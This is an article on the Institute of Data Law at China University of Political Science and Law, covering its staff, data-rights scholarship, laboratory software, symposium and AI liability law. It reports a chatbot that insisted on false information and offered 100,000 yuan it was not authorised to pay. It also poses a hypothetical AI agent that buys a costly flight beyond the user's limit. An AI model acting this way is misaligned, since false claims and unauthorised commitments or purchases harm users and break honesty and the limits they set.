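# The Institute of Data Law at China University of Political Science and Law: history, staff and research

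## The institute: founding, structure and staff

The Institute of Data Law (数据法治研究院) is a research and teaching body of China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in Beijing. Its scholars study how the law should treat data, algorithms, online platforms and artificial intelligence. CUPL dates from 1952 and is part of the Ministry of Education's system. It is one of China's best-known law universities, and also teaches subjects such as politics, economics, management and history. CUPL's *About our school* lists more than 300,000 graduates and two Beijing campuses, Haidian and Changping.

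### Founding and names

It is unclear when CUPL set up the institute, or by what decision. No founding notice from the university or the Ministry of Education has been found. The earliest dated evidence of the institute is the staff page of the law professor Zhang Linghan, which China University of Political Science and Law (2022) posted on the institute's website on 25 June 2022, so the institute probably existed by that summer. The page also mentions work from 2024, so someone has revised it since, and not everything on it dates from 2022.

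The institute is a unit of CUPL, with its own teaching staff and a website under the university's domain. Whether it has separate legal standing is unknown, but that would be unusual. Chinese universities can decide for themselves which internal departments to open, so CUPL probably made the decision to found the institute. It may have grown out of CUPL's Center for Competition Law, because Shi Jianzhong, who was dean of the institute in October 2026, was running that center in December 2024. This is a guess based on overlapping people and subjects, and no document supports it.

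The institute's Chinese name, 数据法治研究院, literally means something like "research institute for data and the rule of law". CUPL's own English version is "Institute of Data Law".

By October 2026 the institute also had a second Chinese name. Legal Daily's *聚中外法治智慧 绘数智治理蓝图*, a report of 24 October 2026 on a symposium at CUPL, gives the institute's name as 数据法治研究院（数据法学院）, with "School of Data Law" in brackets after the older name. CUPL may have added the second name fairly recently, since Zhang's staff page, edited in 2024 or later, has only the older one. This is weak evidence, because universities are slow to update such pages.

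The institute's two names suggest that CUPL wants it to both teach and do research. 法学院 is the ordinary Chinese term for a law school, which enrols students and runs courses, whereas a 研究院 is primarily a research institute. The teaching includes at least doctoral work, since Zhang is a doctoral supervisor there. It is unclear whether the institute offers its own degree in data law or takes undergraduates.

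### The laboratory, the "111 Plan" base and the Beijing centre

The institute seldom hosts events alone. Legal Daily listed four joint hosts for the October 2026 symposium, and a reader who sees their names separately could easily take them for unrelated organisations.

| Body | Chinese name | Standing | Head in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Data Law (School of Data Law) | 数据法治研究院（数据法学院） | Unit of CUPL | Shi Jianzhong |
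| Data Law Laboratory | 数据法治实验室 | Ministry of Education laboratory at CUPL | Shi Jianzhong |
| "111 Plan" base for data law | 数据法治学科创新引智基地 | Base under a national programme for universities | Unknown |
| Beijing centre for the law of emerging fields | 北京市数字时代首都新兴领域法治创新中心 | Beijing municipal centre, judging by its name | Unknown |

The laboratory's status comes from a Ministry of Education scheme for "philosophy and social science laboratories", which is meant to equip the humanities and social sciences with the methods of data science. Sun Yat-sen University, for example, has a laboratory that applies big data and AI to management research. The ministry approved it at the end of 2021, at a preliminary "cultivation" stage. CUPL's laboratory may have been approved in the same round or a later one.

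The "111 Plan" is a national programme for bringing foreign scholars into Chinese university departments, and a "base" is a group in one discipline that belongs to the programme. The Beijing centre's full name translates roughly as the Beijing innovation centre for the rule of law in the capital's emerging fields in the digital age.

The four bodies are most likely one circle of people working under several names, each of which brings recognition from a different authority. The best evidence is that Shi heads both the institute and the laboratory. The symposium is further evidence. The organisers held its opening ceremony in the laboratory, where the laboratory released two software products and the institute proposed an international alliance for the study of data and AI law. Roughly, the laboratory may build tools while the institute handles scholarship and academic ties. There is much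 less evidence about the base and the Beijing centre. They co-hosted the symposium and their subjects overlap with the institute's, but it is not known who runs them or whether they have their own staff.

The laboratory may also rank above the institute. Legal Daily listed the laboratory first among the hosts and gave Shi's post there before his deanship. Chinese official reports tend to order names and titles carefully. A laboratory that bears the ministry's name probably has more standing outside CUPL than an institute the university can open by itself.

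### Shi Jianzhong

Shi's main field is competition law, which stops companies from fixing prices, abusing a dominant position or gaining one through mergers. He earned his master's and doctoral degrees at CUPL and has been a professor there since 2003. According to his faculty page, *SHI Jianzhong* (China University of Political Science and Law, 2024), he has also directed the university library since 2012 and been a vice president of the university since 2015. From 2008 to 2011 he was vice president of Yili Normal University in Xinjiang, as one of a group of officials the Communist Party's Organization Department had picked to support the region.

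He came to data law late, after working on company law and then competition law. He published a book on convertible corporate debt in 2000 and another on corporate law in 2006. A commentary on China's Anti-monopoly Law followed in 2008, the year the law took effect, and then a collection of the competition laws of thirty-one countries. By 2018 he was editing a volume on antitrust in the internet industry.

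In a 2020 article in the journal *China Legal Science*, Shi examined "tacit algorithmic collusion", in which rival firms' pricing software settles on high prices without any agreement between the firms. Because the usual rules against cartels apply to agreements, he proposed using collective dominance instead, a doctrine that treats several companies together as holding one dominant position. Also in 2020, the Beijing Municipal Social Science Fund backed his study of personal information at the Beijing Winter Olympics, including its transfer abroad.

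Much of this work has been close to government. The same faculty page has him as:

- a member of the expert group that advises the State Council's Anti-monopoly Committee
- a legal adviser to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecoms and much of the technology industry
- deputy head of the expert group for drafting a telecommunications law
- a member of the expert group on amending the Anti-monopoly Law
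- convenor of a Ministry of Commerce advisory group on trade and competition negotiations.

In 2019 the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority, supported his research on fair competition review, in which Chinese public bodies check whether their own rules harm competition. The laboratory now makes software for these reviews, which suggests that his interests have shaped what it builds.

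CUPL lists his posts at the library and the competition centre on that faculty page, but mentions neither the institute nor the laboratory. He may have become dean after December 2024, or CUPL may have overlooked the post.

It is also uncertain whether he is still a vice president of CUPL. He was one in April 2025, when *Inauguration of the Institute of Law-Based Governance of Xinjiang at CUPL* (Sun, 2025) reported that the university and the Xinjiang regional government had opened a joint institute with Shi as its first dean. Eighteen months later, Legal Daily gave only his two data law titles, in a report that gave the full titles of Jiang Zeting, the university's Party secretary, who spoke at the opening. Chinese reports of this kind don't usually omit a senior post, so Shi may well have stepped down, but CUPL may simply have wanted him there as dean.

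### Zhang Linghan and the other staff

Zhang, a professor at the institute, came to data law from private law. She earned her bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at Jilin University's law school in north-eastern China, and was later a visiting scholar at Cornell University. Her university staff page still lists civil and commercial law as a research interest alongside data law, and she sits on the council of China's society for family law research. One of her two books is about tort liability (the private-law rules on who must pay for harm) and virtual property online. The other, *Governing Power*, is about regulating algorithms. Her background in private law helps to explain why her later work on AI often returns to liability. She has also run projects on algorithm regulation and AI governance funded by the National Social Science Foundation of China.

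Her best-known public post was on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI, which advised the secretary-general on how the world should govern the technology. She was one of its two Chinese experts. In China, she sits on the Ministry of Public Security's legal advisory committee for cybersecurity and on a science and technology committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. She is also a member of a national committee on information security law and of the council of the China Law Society's group for internet and information law. The English half of the page also lists a "National Group of AI Ethics and Guidelines", which is missing from the Chinese half. In 2024 she was the lead drafter of the scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law.

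Her staff page describes her as a pioneer in her field, but staff pages are promotional, so the claim calls for some caution. Her committee seats are harder to exaggerate. Through them she, like Shi, advises the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology on matters she also writes about as an academic. This gives the institute's scholars a chance to influence rule-making that most law professors lack. It may also make them slower to criticise the resulting rules, although a list of appointments isn't enough to establish that.

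In July 2026 the Shanghai news outlet The Paper interviewed Zhang, and its editors introduced her with another title, dean of CUPL's Institute of AI Law (人工智能法研究院). The interview also ran on NetEase as *法学何为｜张凌寒：法律如何回应人工智能时代的责任追问？* (2026). Despite its similar name, the Institute of AI Law is separate from the Institute of Data Law, and it was not among the four hosts of the October symposium. Its founding date is unknown, and it is unclear whether it is connected to the "Centre for AI Legal Studies" that the university lists under its College of Comparative Law.

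It is unclear whether Zhang left the Institute of Data Law when she took the new job. Her staff page at China University of Political Science and Law lists her as a professor at the institute, but the latest year on the page is 2024, two years before The Paper's interview. She may have moved since then, or she may equally hold both posts, which is fairly common in Chinese universities. In that case, The Paper would naturally have given only the more senior title.

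The institute's website lists Zhang under "teachers of this institute" (本院教师), a heading that implies Zhang has colleagues there and perhaps that part-time or visiting teachers form a separate group. The names and fields of the other staff are unknown, as is the number who work there full time.

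## Data and competition law: the laboratory, its software and its conferences

The institute seems never to have published a definition of "data law" (数据法学), so the best guide to the term is the work of its dean, Shi Jianzhong. In 2023 he published an article in the journal *中外法学* on the legal concept of data and on data law as a discipline. He developed its ideas in *数据分层确权的法理构造* (2025), an article about rights in data. He signed the later article as a professor of the "Institute of Data Law (Laboratory)", as if the institute and the laboratory were one body.

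In his account, data law deals with the relations between people that arise around data. Its basic concept is data processing, which covers everything from collecting and storing data to publishing it. Its central question is which rights the people and firms involved should have.

### Separating data from information

Shi first distinguishes three terms that lawyers often confuse. Information is the content that one device sends to another, data is the carrier of that content, and "digital" describes the technical form of the transmission. For example (not one of Shi's), a ride-hailing company's trip log carries information about where a passenger went, but the log itself is a file that the company made and stores. The passenger has a claim to the information, and the company has a claim to the file. Similarly, Jin Yulu (2024), in *立法视角下“信息”与“数据”的四重概念界定与区分*, partly blames the long dispute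 over property in data on legislators and scholars who use "personal information" and "personal data" interchangeably.

In December 2022 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the "Data Twenty Measures", a policy that proposed three separate rights: to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to trade in data products. Shi thinks the policy left the limits of these rights unclear. As a result, firms hoard data, individuals have little reason to supply more of it, and buyers spend heavily on checking where a data set came from. China generated 52.26 zettabytes of data in 2025, 27.3% more than the year before, according to official figures cited in *Data as Intellectual Property* (Huang, Fan and Song, 2026).

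Shi rejects the obvious remedy, ownership. Ownership suits scarce things that one person can use only by excluding others, whereas many firms can hold and use the same data at once. Copying also makes it hard to say which object the owner owns. Because several processors can each create value from the same data, none of them can have all the powers an owner normally has. Shi also objects on competition grounds that ownership would reward large platforms for hoarding data.

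He proposes instead to recognise two groups with an interest in the same data. "Content subjects", whom the data describes, keep their protection for privacy, trade secrets or public security. "Behaviour subjects", who collect, store or process the data, get limited property rights in return for their work and investment.

This leads Shi to criticise the official division of data into personal, enterprise and public data. The three classes overlap because personal data is defined by whom it describes, enterprise data by who produced or holds it, and public data by both. He would instead classify data twice, first by whom it describes and then by who controls or processes it, and in what state.

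A processor can gain rights through consent or contract, by statute, or by doing substantial work on the data. The strength of these rights depends on the state of the data.

| State of the data | Right to hold | Right to use | Right to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Not exclusive; content subjects may authorise other processors | Within the authorisation or original purpose | Limited, and only after removal of sensitive details |
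| Structured and stored | Exclusive for the structured version only | As for raw data | As for raw data |
| Derived by analysis or modelling | Exclusive, but without tracing back to the raw data | Free after removal of sensitive details | Free after removal of sensitive details |
| In transit | Depends on the data carried | Depends on the data and the transfer agreement | Depends on the data and the transfer agreement |
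| Open | Free, for eligible holders | Free for the permitted purposes | Free for the permitted purposes |

National security, the public interest and personal rights can override a company's property rights in its data.

Shi presents the scheme as a middle way that weakens exclusive control, yet it gives processors exclusive rights to hold derived data, which probably holds much of the commercial value. A large platform could still deny others access to its most valuable data, and much of the task of opening it up would then fall to competition law.

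### Who disagrees

Shi's main opponents think new data rights are unnecessary. Zhou Hanhua (2023), in *数据确权的误区*, argues that data suits only a liability rule, under which people can use data without permission but must pay for any harm they cause. He says Chinese law already protects data more strongly than that, so new rights would serve no practical purpose. They would also have to be a bundle of rights spread over many holders. Zhou expects this to lead to an "anticommons", where so many people can block the use of a resource that it goes to waste.

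Shi has a good answer to a related objection, that data needs no protection from overuse because using it doesn't use it up. He replies that illegal collection or sale can still harm the information in the data. He also accepts that exclusive ownership would obstruct the flow of data, and argues that limited rights would give traders more confidence. But this does little to answer Zhou, who worries about the number of rights as well as their strength. Under Shi's scheme, a buyer might have to deal with the people described in the data and with several processors, each holding different rights.

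Neither side has much evidence about what would happen in practice. China now has three parallel systems, which register data as intellectual property, as property and as a financial asset. China IPR, the blog that carried the article by Huang and colleagues, reports that registrations are booming but trading markets are immature, and that firms use most registered data in their internal products. That fits Zhou's view that formal rights alone don't make data circulate. Shi could reply that the certificates are too weak to be a fair test, since courts treat data intellectual property certificates only as preliminary evidence.

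Other scholars want stronger property rights than Shi does. Ji Hailong (2018), in *数据的私法定位与保护*, distinguished data files from the information in them, much as Shi does, but concluded that whoever makes a file should own it. He thought a file was separate and controllable enough to be an object of ownership, and that the law of possession, bankruptcy and enforcement needed it to be one. So this distinction doesn't settle the question of ownership. Shi's argument depends much more on his claim that ownership is unsuited to something so easy to copy and share.

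Liu Wenjie (2023), in *数据产权的法律表达*, proposes giving the producer of data one general right, centred on control over access. Like Shi, Wang Liming (2023), in *数据何以确权*, separates the sources of data from its processors, but he gives processors a fuller property right, including the power to dispose of the data. Yang Dong and Bai Yin (2023), in *数据“利益束”*, prefer a flexible "bundle of interests" to exclusive rights.

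### The laboratory's two products

The Data Law Laboratory released two software products on 24 October 2026. 智护经营 is a research platform for the rules of online platforms, and 数智致公 is the "international version" of a system for fair competition review. Legal Daily gave little more than their names. Their inputs, outputs and users are unknown, and no published test of their accuracy is known. The description below of how they work is inferred from their names and the legal background.

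Platform rules are the terms that a company such as an online marketplace sets for its sellers and users. *平台规则的合法性控制*, an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, explains that lawyers worry about these rules because users have little chance to negotiate them and the operator can use algorithms to affect users' interests directly. Its proposals include filing the rules with the authorities and giving users a say in them. A research platform for such rules would presumably collect their texts and help people search, compare or check them. The product's name means roughly "smart protection for business", which suggests that the intended users include sellers, though researchers and regulators are equally plausible.

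Fair competition review checks government measures for harm to competition before they take effect. It is meant to catch measures such as a city rule that lets only local firms bid for its contracts. The implementing rules that China's market regulator issued in February 2025 (*公平竞争审查条例实施办法*) require the body that drafts a measure to carry out the review. The duty covers laws, regulations, technical standards and agreements with individual companies. The national regulator guides the system, makes spot checks and handles complaints, while local regulators organise it in their own areas.

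The obvious weakness is that officials check their own work, often on policies meant to help local firms. The regulator has been trying to tighten the system, and in 2026 it consulted on a draft amendment to curb local protectionism and make the reviews more binding. Shi has long worked on this problem. His faculty page lists a 2004 project for the Ministry of Commerce on breaking down regional barriers to trade, and a 2016 assessment for the National Development and Reform Commission of the rules against such barriers.

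The laboratory's system probably flags clauses in draft policies that may break the rules, for drafting bodies or regulators to examine. There is some demand for such tools. In July 2026 the market regulator in Guangxi, in southern China, announced a campaign to tighten reviews with the help of an AI platform, according to MLex's *China's Guangxi steps up fair-competition reviews with AI platform, policy audit* (2026). It is not known whether that platform has any link to the laboratory. The "international version" could be a translation of a Chinese tool, or a version that covers foreign law, which would be much harder to build.

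Accuracy matters because officials may treat a clean result as clearance even when the software has missed an illegal clause, and they will learn to ignore it if it flags too many harmless ones. The laboratory could test the software on old policies that regulators have already judged, and publish both error rates. Even an accurate tool wouldn't be enough by itself. In *计算型反垄断*, a study of computing in competition enforcement, Wang Jiajia (2024) warns that computing has a limited effect and needs better market data and changes in how regulators work.

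The release isn't strong evidence of technical success either, since such launches have become common at Chinese law conferences. Liu (2026), in *2026人工智能全球治理会议在京举行*, reported that a conference hosted by the University of International Business and Economics in July 2026 included the release of Legal Compass, a language model for foreign-related law. Chen (2026), in *专家学者共商智能体时代的数字法治与知识产权*, reported that in November two universities in Nanjing presented AI tools at the same forum, one for intellectual property services and one for anti-corruption work.

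### The October 2026 symposium

The laboratory launched its products at the two-day International Symposium on Data and AI Law, which it hosted with the institute and two related bodies. Legal Daily reported participants from the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) and from ten countries, apparently including China, but didn't name the countries. The programme compared rules in the United States, the European Union, Latin America, East Asia and Central Asia, though participants may not have come from all of these places.

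Three sessions covered the circulation of data, the use of digital technology in the legal system, and AI governance, including algorithm regulation and legal liability. Two round tables covered international comparison and competition law. Topics included personalised pricing, platforms that favour their own products, the ethical risks of human-like AI agents, and prosecutors' use of data tools in legal supervision.

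Legal Daily described an enthusiastic response to the institute's proposal for an international alliance (数智法学国际联盟) but mentioned no members, charter or starting date, so the alliance may be only an idea so far. The article is favourable throughout and summarises none of the papers, so readers cannot judge the quality of the discussion.

No dated record of an earlier conference, book series or collective report by the institute has been found. The institute may well have organised or published some, since Chinese universities often announce such things only on their own websites or social media.

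### Is digital law a bubble?

The symposium's organisers wanted to bring law together with computing and information science. Critics doubt that Chinese scholars of "digital law" (数字法学), the wider field that includes data law, internet law and AI law, usually manage this. They don't single out the institute.

Song and Zhao (2024) survey the field in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）* and report the charge that it produces an "academic bubble". They trace the charge to a 2019 article by the law professor Liu Yanhong, who argued that AI poses no challenge to the foundations of law and only requires lawyers to apply existing knowledge to new situations. Song and Zhao accept part of the criticism. They write that some scholars relabel technical problems as legal ones or force computing terms onto law. They add that many follow whatever topic is fashionable, and make mistakes because they lack the basics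 of economics or computer science.

They reply that deeper work has begun, such as computer analysis of large sets of legal data and formal models of legal reasoning. They expect the field to use technology first as a tool, then study the legal problems it creates, and finally rebuild legal theory around it. They think most Chinese research is still in the first two stages and may stay there for a long time.

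Sun Jianwei (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學*, defends digital law more fully against critics who say it has no code of its own and no distinct method. Sun answers that several accepted branches of law have no single code either, and that it makes no sense to require a new discipline to be mature before it is allowed to form. Digital law has its own problems, a growing body of knowledge, degree programmes and research societies. The central authorities have also named it as a new discipline to be developed faster.

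Sun, deputy editor of *东方法学*, the journal that published Liu's attack, counted articles in leading Chinese journals. Digital law made up 8.9% of law articles in 2016 and 23.4% in 2024. The count is generous because it includes any law article found under one of 13 subject terms, among them "robot" and "personal information". The increase also doesn't refute the charge that the field is a bubble, since a bubble would also produce more articles.

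Sun concedes that too many articles list the risks of a new technology and then propose vague remedies, and that some authors get their ideas about technology from science fiction. His defence is therefore a better argument for the field's right to exist than for its current output.

Cooperation with computer scientists would be one way to improve it, and some is already happening elsewhere. In November 2026 the China Computer Federation organised a conference on computational law, with Zhejiang University's law school and other university bodies as partners, according to 法治网's *CCF计算法学分会第五届学术年会* (2026). Judges also took part, as did staff from Alibaba and Tencent. CUPL's laboratory may work with engineers in a similar way, since it would need programmers to make its software, but it is unknown who they were or how much they and the lawyers learned from each other.

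## Zhang Linghan's research on algorithms and liability for AI

Zhang Linghan's proposals are fairly specific, which counts against the complaint that digital law offers only vague remedies. In December 2025 a court in Hangzhou decided a case that gives some idea of what effect her proposals would have in practice.

By 2019 Zhang was writing about the new rights that people need against intelligent algorithms, a subject she developed in her book *Governing Power*. In 2024 she published *论数据信息损害的承认与救济*, a theory of the harm that misused data can cause. That year she and Chen Zengbao of the Hangzhou Internet Court also wrote about regulating algorithms in *算法技术的法律规制*, and she wrote about a national AI law in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*. By July 2026, when she spoke to The Paper, she had moved on to chatbots that give false information and to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user.

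### Why she treats algorithms as power

Delivery riders illustrate Zhang's argument. The platform's software assigns their orders and sets the time limit and pay for each delivery. Riders can't bargain with the software or see how it produces its decisions. A human manager who fined a worker could hear the worker's side, but software can impose the fine automatically. Zhang told The Paper that the technical "black box" has partly replaced due process in the management of labour, so workers controlled by an algorithm have nowhere to appeal.

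Someone who can set another person's income and hours without explanation has power over that person. The law usually responds to power with procedures such as published rules, a right of appeal and outside review. This last step is a reconstruction of Zhang's reasoning, but it fits the title of her book and the duties she proposes.

Chen Canqi (2023), in *平台滥用算法权力的法律规制*, traces platforms' algorithmic power to their technical skill, their data and contact with users, and their capital. He thinks platforms abuse this power when they misuse data, maliciously block rivals or users, or discriminate.

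Not everyone accepts the term "algorithmic power". In their review of research on algorithms in management, Bao, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite Zhang's 2022 work on the subject, but also cite scholars who think algorithms have no power of their own. Hao Zhibin (2023) also reports in *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制* that Chinese scholars dispute the definition. Chen treats the algorithm as the platform's agent and would apply the law to the platform. Chen's wording is probably safer, but the choice makes little difference to Zhang's proposals, since the duties she proposes fall on companies.

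### Duties for platforms that manage workers

China began to regulate these algorithms after a public scandal. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described riders who ran red lights to meet delivery times set by software. The companies Meituan and Ele.me then controlled 98% of the market, which had about six million riders. In July 2021, according to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), seven agencies told platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. New rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and Article 20 requires platforms that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article had prompted these provisions.

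It is unknown whether Zhang worked on Article 20. According to her university staff page, she has advised on several laws and regulations about algorithms. In an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2023) names her among the notable scholars in China's debates on AI governance.

According to Zhang, platforms must already disclose their rules on orders, pay, working hours, rewards and penalties, and explain roughly how these rules work. In the interview with The Paper, she proposes further checks. Regulators would grade algorithms by risk and concentrate on those that dispatch work. Independent testers would look for discrimination and breaches of privacy. No algorithm could override a worker's rights to rest, pay and fair employment.

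Workers could also complain to regulators or the courts. The labour, internet, transport and market regulators would supervise platforms jointly, and courts would review whether a rule is lawful and whether the platform applied it reasonably. Judges could order a platform to produce documents and hold any obstruction of evidence against the platform, while protecting trade secrets.

The power to demand documents may be the most useful part, because without the platform's records, a rider who loses pay for lateness can hardly prove that the time limit was impossible to meet.

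Some of Zhang's colleagues doubt that disclosure does much good. Shen Weiwei of CUPL's law school argues in *算法透明原则的迷思* that transparency in advance is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and would rather hold companies accountable afterwards. An Jincheng disagrees in *算法透明层次论* (2023). He thinks techniques for explaining AI have improved enough to make transparency workable, and that it has value in itself because it lets people supervise algorithmic power.

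Zhang's scheme can withstand much of Shen's criticism. Riders mostly need to know the rules on pay and penalties, which a company can publish without its code, and court review is a form of accountability after the event. But if a machine-learning model sets the time limit from a huge number of past trips, riders may learn very little from a published summary.

### What algorithm filing can and cannot do

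Algorithm filing requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to register certain algorithms with the internet regulator. They must file within ten working days of starting the service. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, providers must describe how they trained and deployed the algorithm, including the data sets used, and carry out their own security assessment. The regulator then publishes a shortened version of the filing. Later rules extended the duty to generative AI.

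Zhang told The Paper that filing is one of the ways China protects safety while leaving room for innovation. Her view of its limits is less clear, but she also wants independent tests and court review of platforms' decisions, which suggests she doesn't think filing is enough.

Sheehan notes that in the public version of its filing, Meituan claims that its software makes four estimates of the delivery time and chooses the longest. Regulators can hold Meituan to that statement, but a rider can't use it to find out why an order had a particular deadline, and the filing alone doesn't prove that the software works as described. Sheehan adds that, by anecdotal accounts, riders' conditions were still gruelling in 2024.

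Filing also depends on officials understanding what companies submit. In early meetings about the registry, companies reportedly had to explain their algorithms in metaphors because officials knew so little about the technology. Officials have probably learned a good deal since then.

Legal scholars have found other problems. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, writes that the legal nature of filing is disputed, that companies lack clear limits on what they must submit, and that the public has no proper mechanism for access. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025) finds that filing has pushed companies to check themselves, but that agencies don't fully carry out their duties. It proposes clearer standards for examining filings, more inspections and better information sharing between agencies.

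### The Hangzhou case

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan, in south-western China. The chatbot gave him wrong information about one of the college's campuses. When Liang objected, it still said that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after he gave it information from the college's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

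The Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 described the judgment in detail in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), calling the case China's first over harm from an AI "hallucination", meaning false output presented as fact. The court rejected the claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), and neither side appealed.

The judges dealt with the promise first. An AI system is not a person in Chinese civil law, so it can't bind itself or serve as the company's agent or messenger. They decided that the promise didn't count as the company's own either, because the company hadn't used the model to make such an offer and had never indicated that it would accept whatever the model generated. Liang also had no good reason to rely on a promise that the software had produced at random.

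The false information was a harder question. If the chatbot were a product, the company might have been liable for a defect without any fault. The court classed it as a service, so the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code applied. It reasoned that:

- a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard
- its text usually isn't highly dangerous
- the provider can't sufficiently foresee or control what it writes
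- liability without fault might hold back the industry.

The court then said that reasonable care requires a provider to strictly screen out illegal content, warn users prominently about errors, and use the industry's usual techniques to improve accuracy. The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant material before it answers. The judges therefore found no fault.

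The judges saw the provider's duties as changing with the technology and its uses. Zhang and Chen Zengbao had made a similar argument in 2024, for governing algorithms according to context. The idea is common in the field, so the similarity doesn't show that their paper influenced the judges.

Liang also failed to prove any loss. He said he had missed his chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing the claim, but he offered no valid evidence. The court added that the error hadn't materially affected his decision about applying.

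### What Zhang's proposal would change

Zhang thinks the case exposes a weakness in Chinese law's concept of damage. Tort law compensates only harm that it recognises, and she says courts often dismiss claims for non-material harm on the ground that the victim suffered no substantive loss. She calls the missing category data information harm (数据信息损害), which covers non-material harm from the illegal collection or misuse of personal information, from algorithmic discrimination and from false AI output.

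In the abstract of *论数据信息损害的承认与救济* ("On the Recognition and Remedy of Data and Information Harm"), Zhang argues that the traditional idea of harm grew out of industrial production, so the law can revise it now that production has changed. If a company leaks a million people's phone numbers, for example, each person faces slightly more risk of fraud and hardly anyone can prove a loss, although the total harm may be large.

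She thinks the law should list direct harms, such as illegal access to personal data or data leaks, and then recognise by type the harms that typically follow from them. Where many people each suffer a little, she favours having an authorised body, such as a prosecutor's office, bring a public interest suit for all of them. The court would award standard sums fixed by law. CSIS, an American think tank, has translated a Chinese essay with the related idea that regulation should depend on the type and severity of the harm an algorithm causes.

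In Liang's case, these reforms would have changed some of the reasoning but not the result.

| Question | The court's finding | Under Zhang's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Did the promise bind the company? | No | No |
| Did Liang suffer harm? | Not proved | Possibly, if the law listed this kind of false output |
| Did the error cause the harm? | No | Easier to prove, if being misled counts as the harm |
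| How much should he receive? | No award | A standard sum, if the company were liable |
| Was the company at fault? | No | No |
| Outcome | Claim rejected | Claim rejected |

The proposal would matter much more against a careless provider. If a company gave no warning and skipped the usual accuracy measures, its users might still lose in court today because none of them could prove a loss. A public interest suit might also help to prove fault, because a prosecutor could collect thousands of mistakes, where Liang could point to only one, and show that the provider should have fixed them.

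The theory doesn't easily cover false output, however. The 2024 abstract is mainly about mishandled personal information and doesn't mention chatbots' factual errors. People have a legal interest in their own data even before a leak costs them money. It is harder to see what interest Liang had in a correct description of a college campus, beyond avoiding the time and money he might lose by relying on a wrong one. Zhang would need a separate argument for compensating such errors, and doesn't give one in the interview.

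### Cost, proof and overlap with existing law

Xiao Wan, who heads the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade division, warns that strict liability could have a "chilling effect" on a young technology. Some error is also hard to avoid. A later report by the news agency Xinhua, reprinted in 浙江法治报 (2026), cites a Tsinghua University team that in February 2025 found hallucination rates above 19% in several popular models, though models have improved a lot since then. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University quoted in the report, thinks it would be unrealistic to make developers answer for every inaccuracy, but says they can't use this as an excuse to neglect their duties.

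This objection mostly doesn't apply to Zhang's proposal, which widens the definition of harm but doesn't require liability without fault. Cost could still be a problem when a provider is at fault. A hypothetical standard award of 100 yuan per user would total 500 million yuan for five million users. The law would probably need a cap, or a discount for companies that repair the damage quickly.

Proof is a more serious difficulty, and Zhang accepts that scattered, cumulative or merely probable harms are hard to identify. For leaks, she can answer that the law should treat the leak itself as the harm, so nobody has to trace a later fraud back to it. Standard sums would then settle the amount of compensation. This works less well for discrimination, because someone still has to show that the algorithm treated one group worse than another. Her proposals on court access to platforms' records would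 help with this.

Existing law may already do enough. Duan Liqiong and Tan Jingyi (2024), two judges at the Guangzhou Internet Court, describe China's first civil public interest suit over facial data. The case established that a company may owe damages for non-material harm if the harm is significant and objective and the company's conduct caused an external risk of leakage. The company can reduce or avoid the payment by taking adequate remedial measures. Established rights may also cover false AI output. In March 2026 the law journal Caijing Faxue published an article by Cheng Xiao of Tsinghua University on liability when generative AI damages someone's reputation.

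The Guangzhou case supports much of what Zhang wants, because it shows that a public interest suit over personal data can work without proof of financial loss. She would go further, since a requirement of significant harm could exclude the small individual harms that worry her most. Her reforms therefore look most useful for those small harms, and largely unnecessary for serious injuries that Chinese courts can already recognise.

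### Who pays when an AI agent goes wrong

Unlike the Hangzhou chatbot, which could only talk about paying compensation, an AI agent may be able to pay it, so Zhang starts with what the user allowed the agent to do. She told The Paper that authorisation should be genuine, clear and continuing, and that a single click of general consent isn't enough. The scope of authorisation should depend on the setting, the kind of action and the level of risk.

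The legal effects of an AI agent's action can belong to the user if the agent acts within valid authority and a statute or contract provides for this. Responsibility for any damage is separate, and Zhang would divide it among the developer, provider, deployer and user according to how much each controlled the system, whether each took proper care, who benefited from the risk and who contributed to the damage.

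Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a train ticket for under 600 yuan, and it buys a 5,000-yuan flight. The user did not authorize this purchase. Zhang would ask whether the companies behind the agent had set a risk threshold, blocked actions beyond it, and required a second confirmation or human intervention for risky steps. If they hadn't, they could be liable for some or all of the loss.

This approach is consistent with the Hangzhou ruling, where the company had never authorised its chatbot to offer compensation. A business that deliberately let an AI agent negotiate refunds would be in a much weaker position, because it would have chosen to deal with customers through the software.

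Other scholars are taking similar positions. In Xie and Zhao (2026), *当AI开始替你决策，犯错了谁担责？*, Zhong Chun of Jinan University argues that regulation must shift from what AI says to what it does. The article also mentions a case about such software that the Guangzhou Internet Court heard in April 2026. In *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭*, Ji Weidong (2026) wants a dedicated law on agents. Zhang prefers a general AI law, followed by narrower rules for particular uses as the technology develops.

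Ji's approach could give companies clearer rules, but a statute written around today's agents might soon be outdated. Zhang's factors are more flexible, which makes their outcomes harder to predict. She doesn't rank them or say what should happen when they conflict, such as when the developer had the most control but the deployer made the most money. To sue, users would also need a reliable record of what they authorised and what the agent did, which the companies they are suing will usually hold.

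## The 2024 scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law

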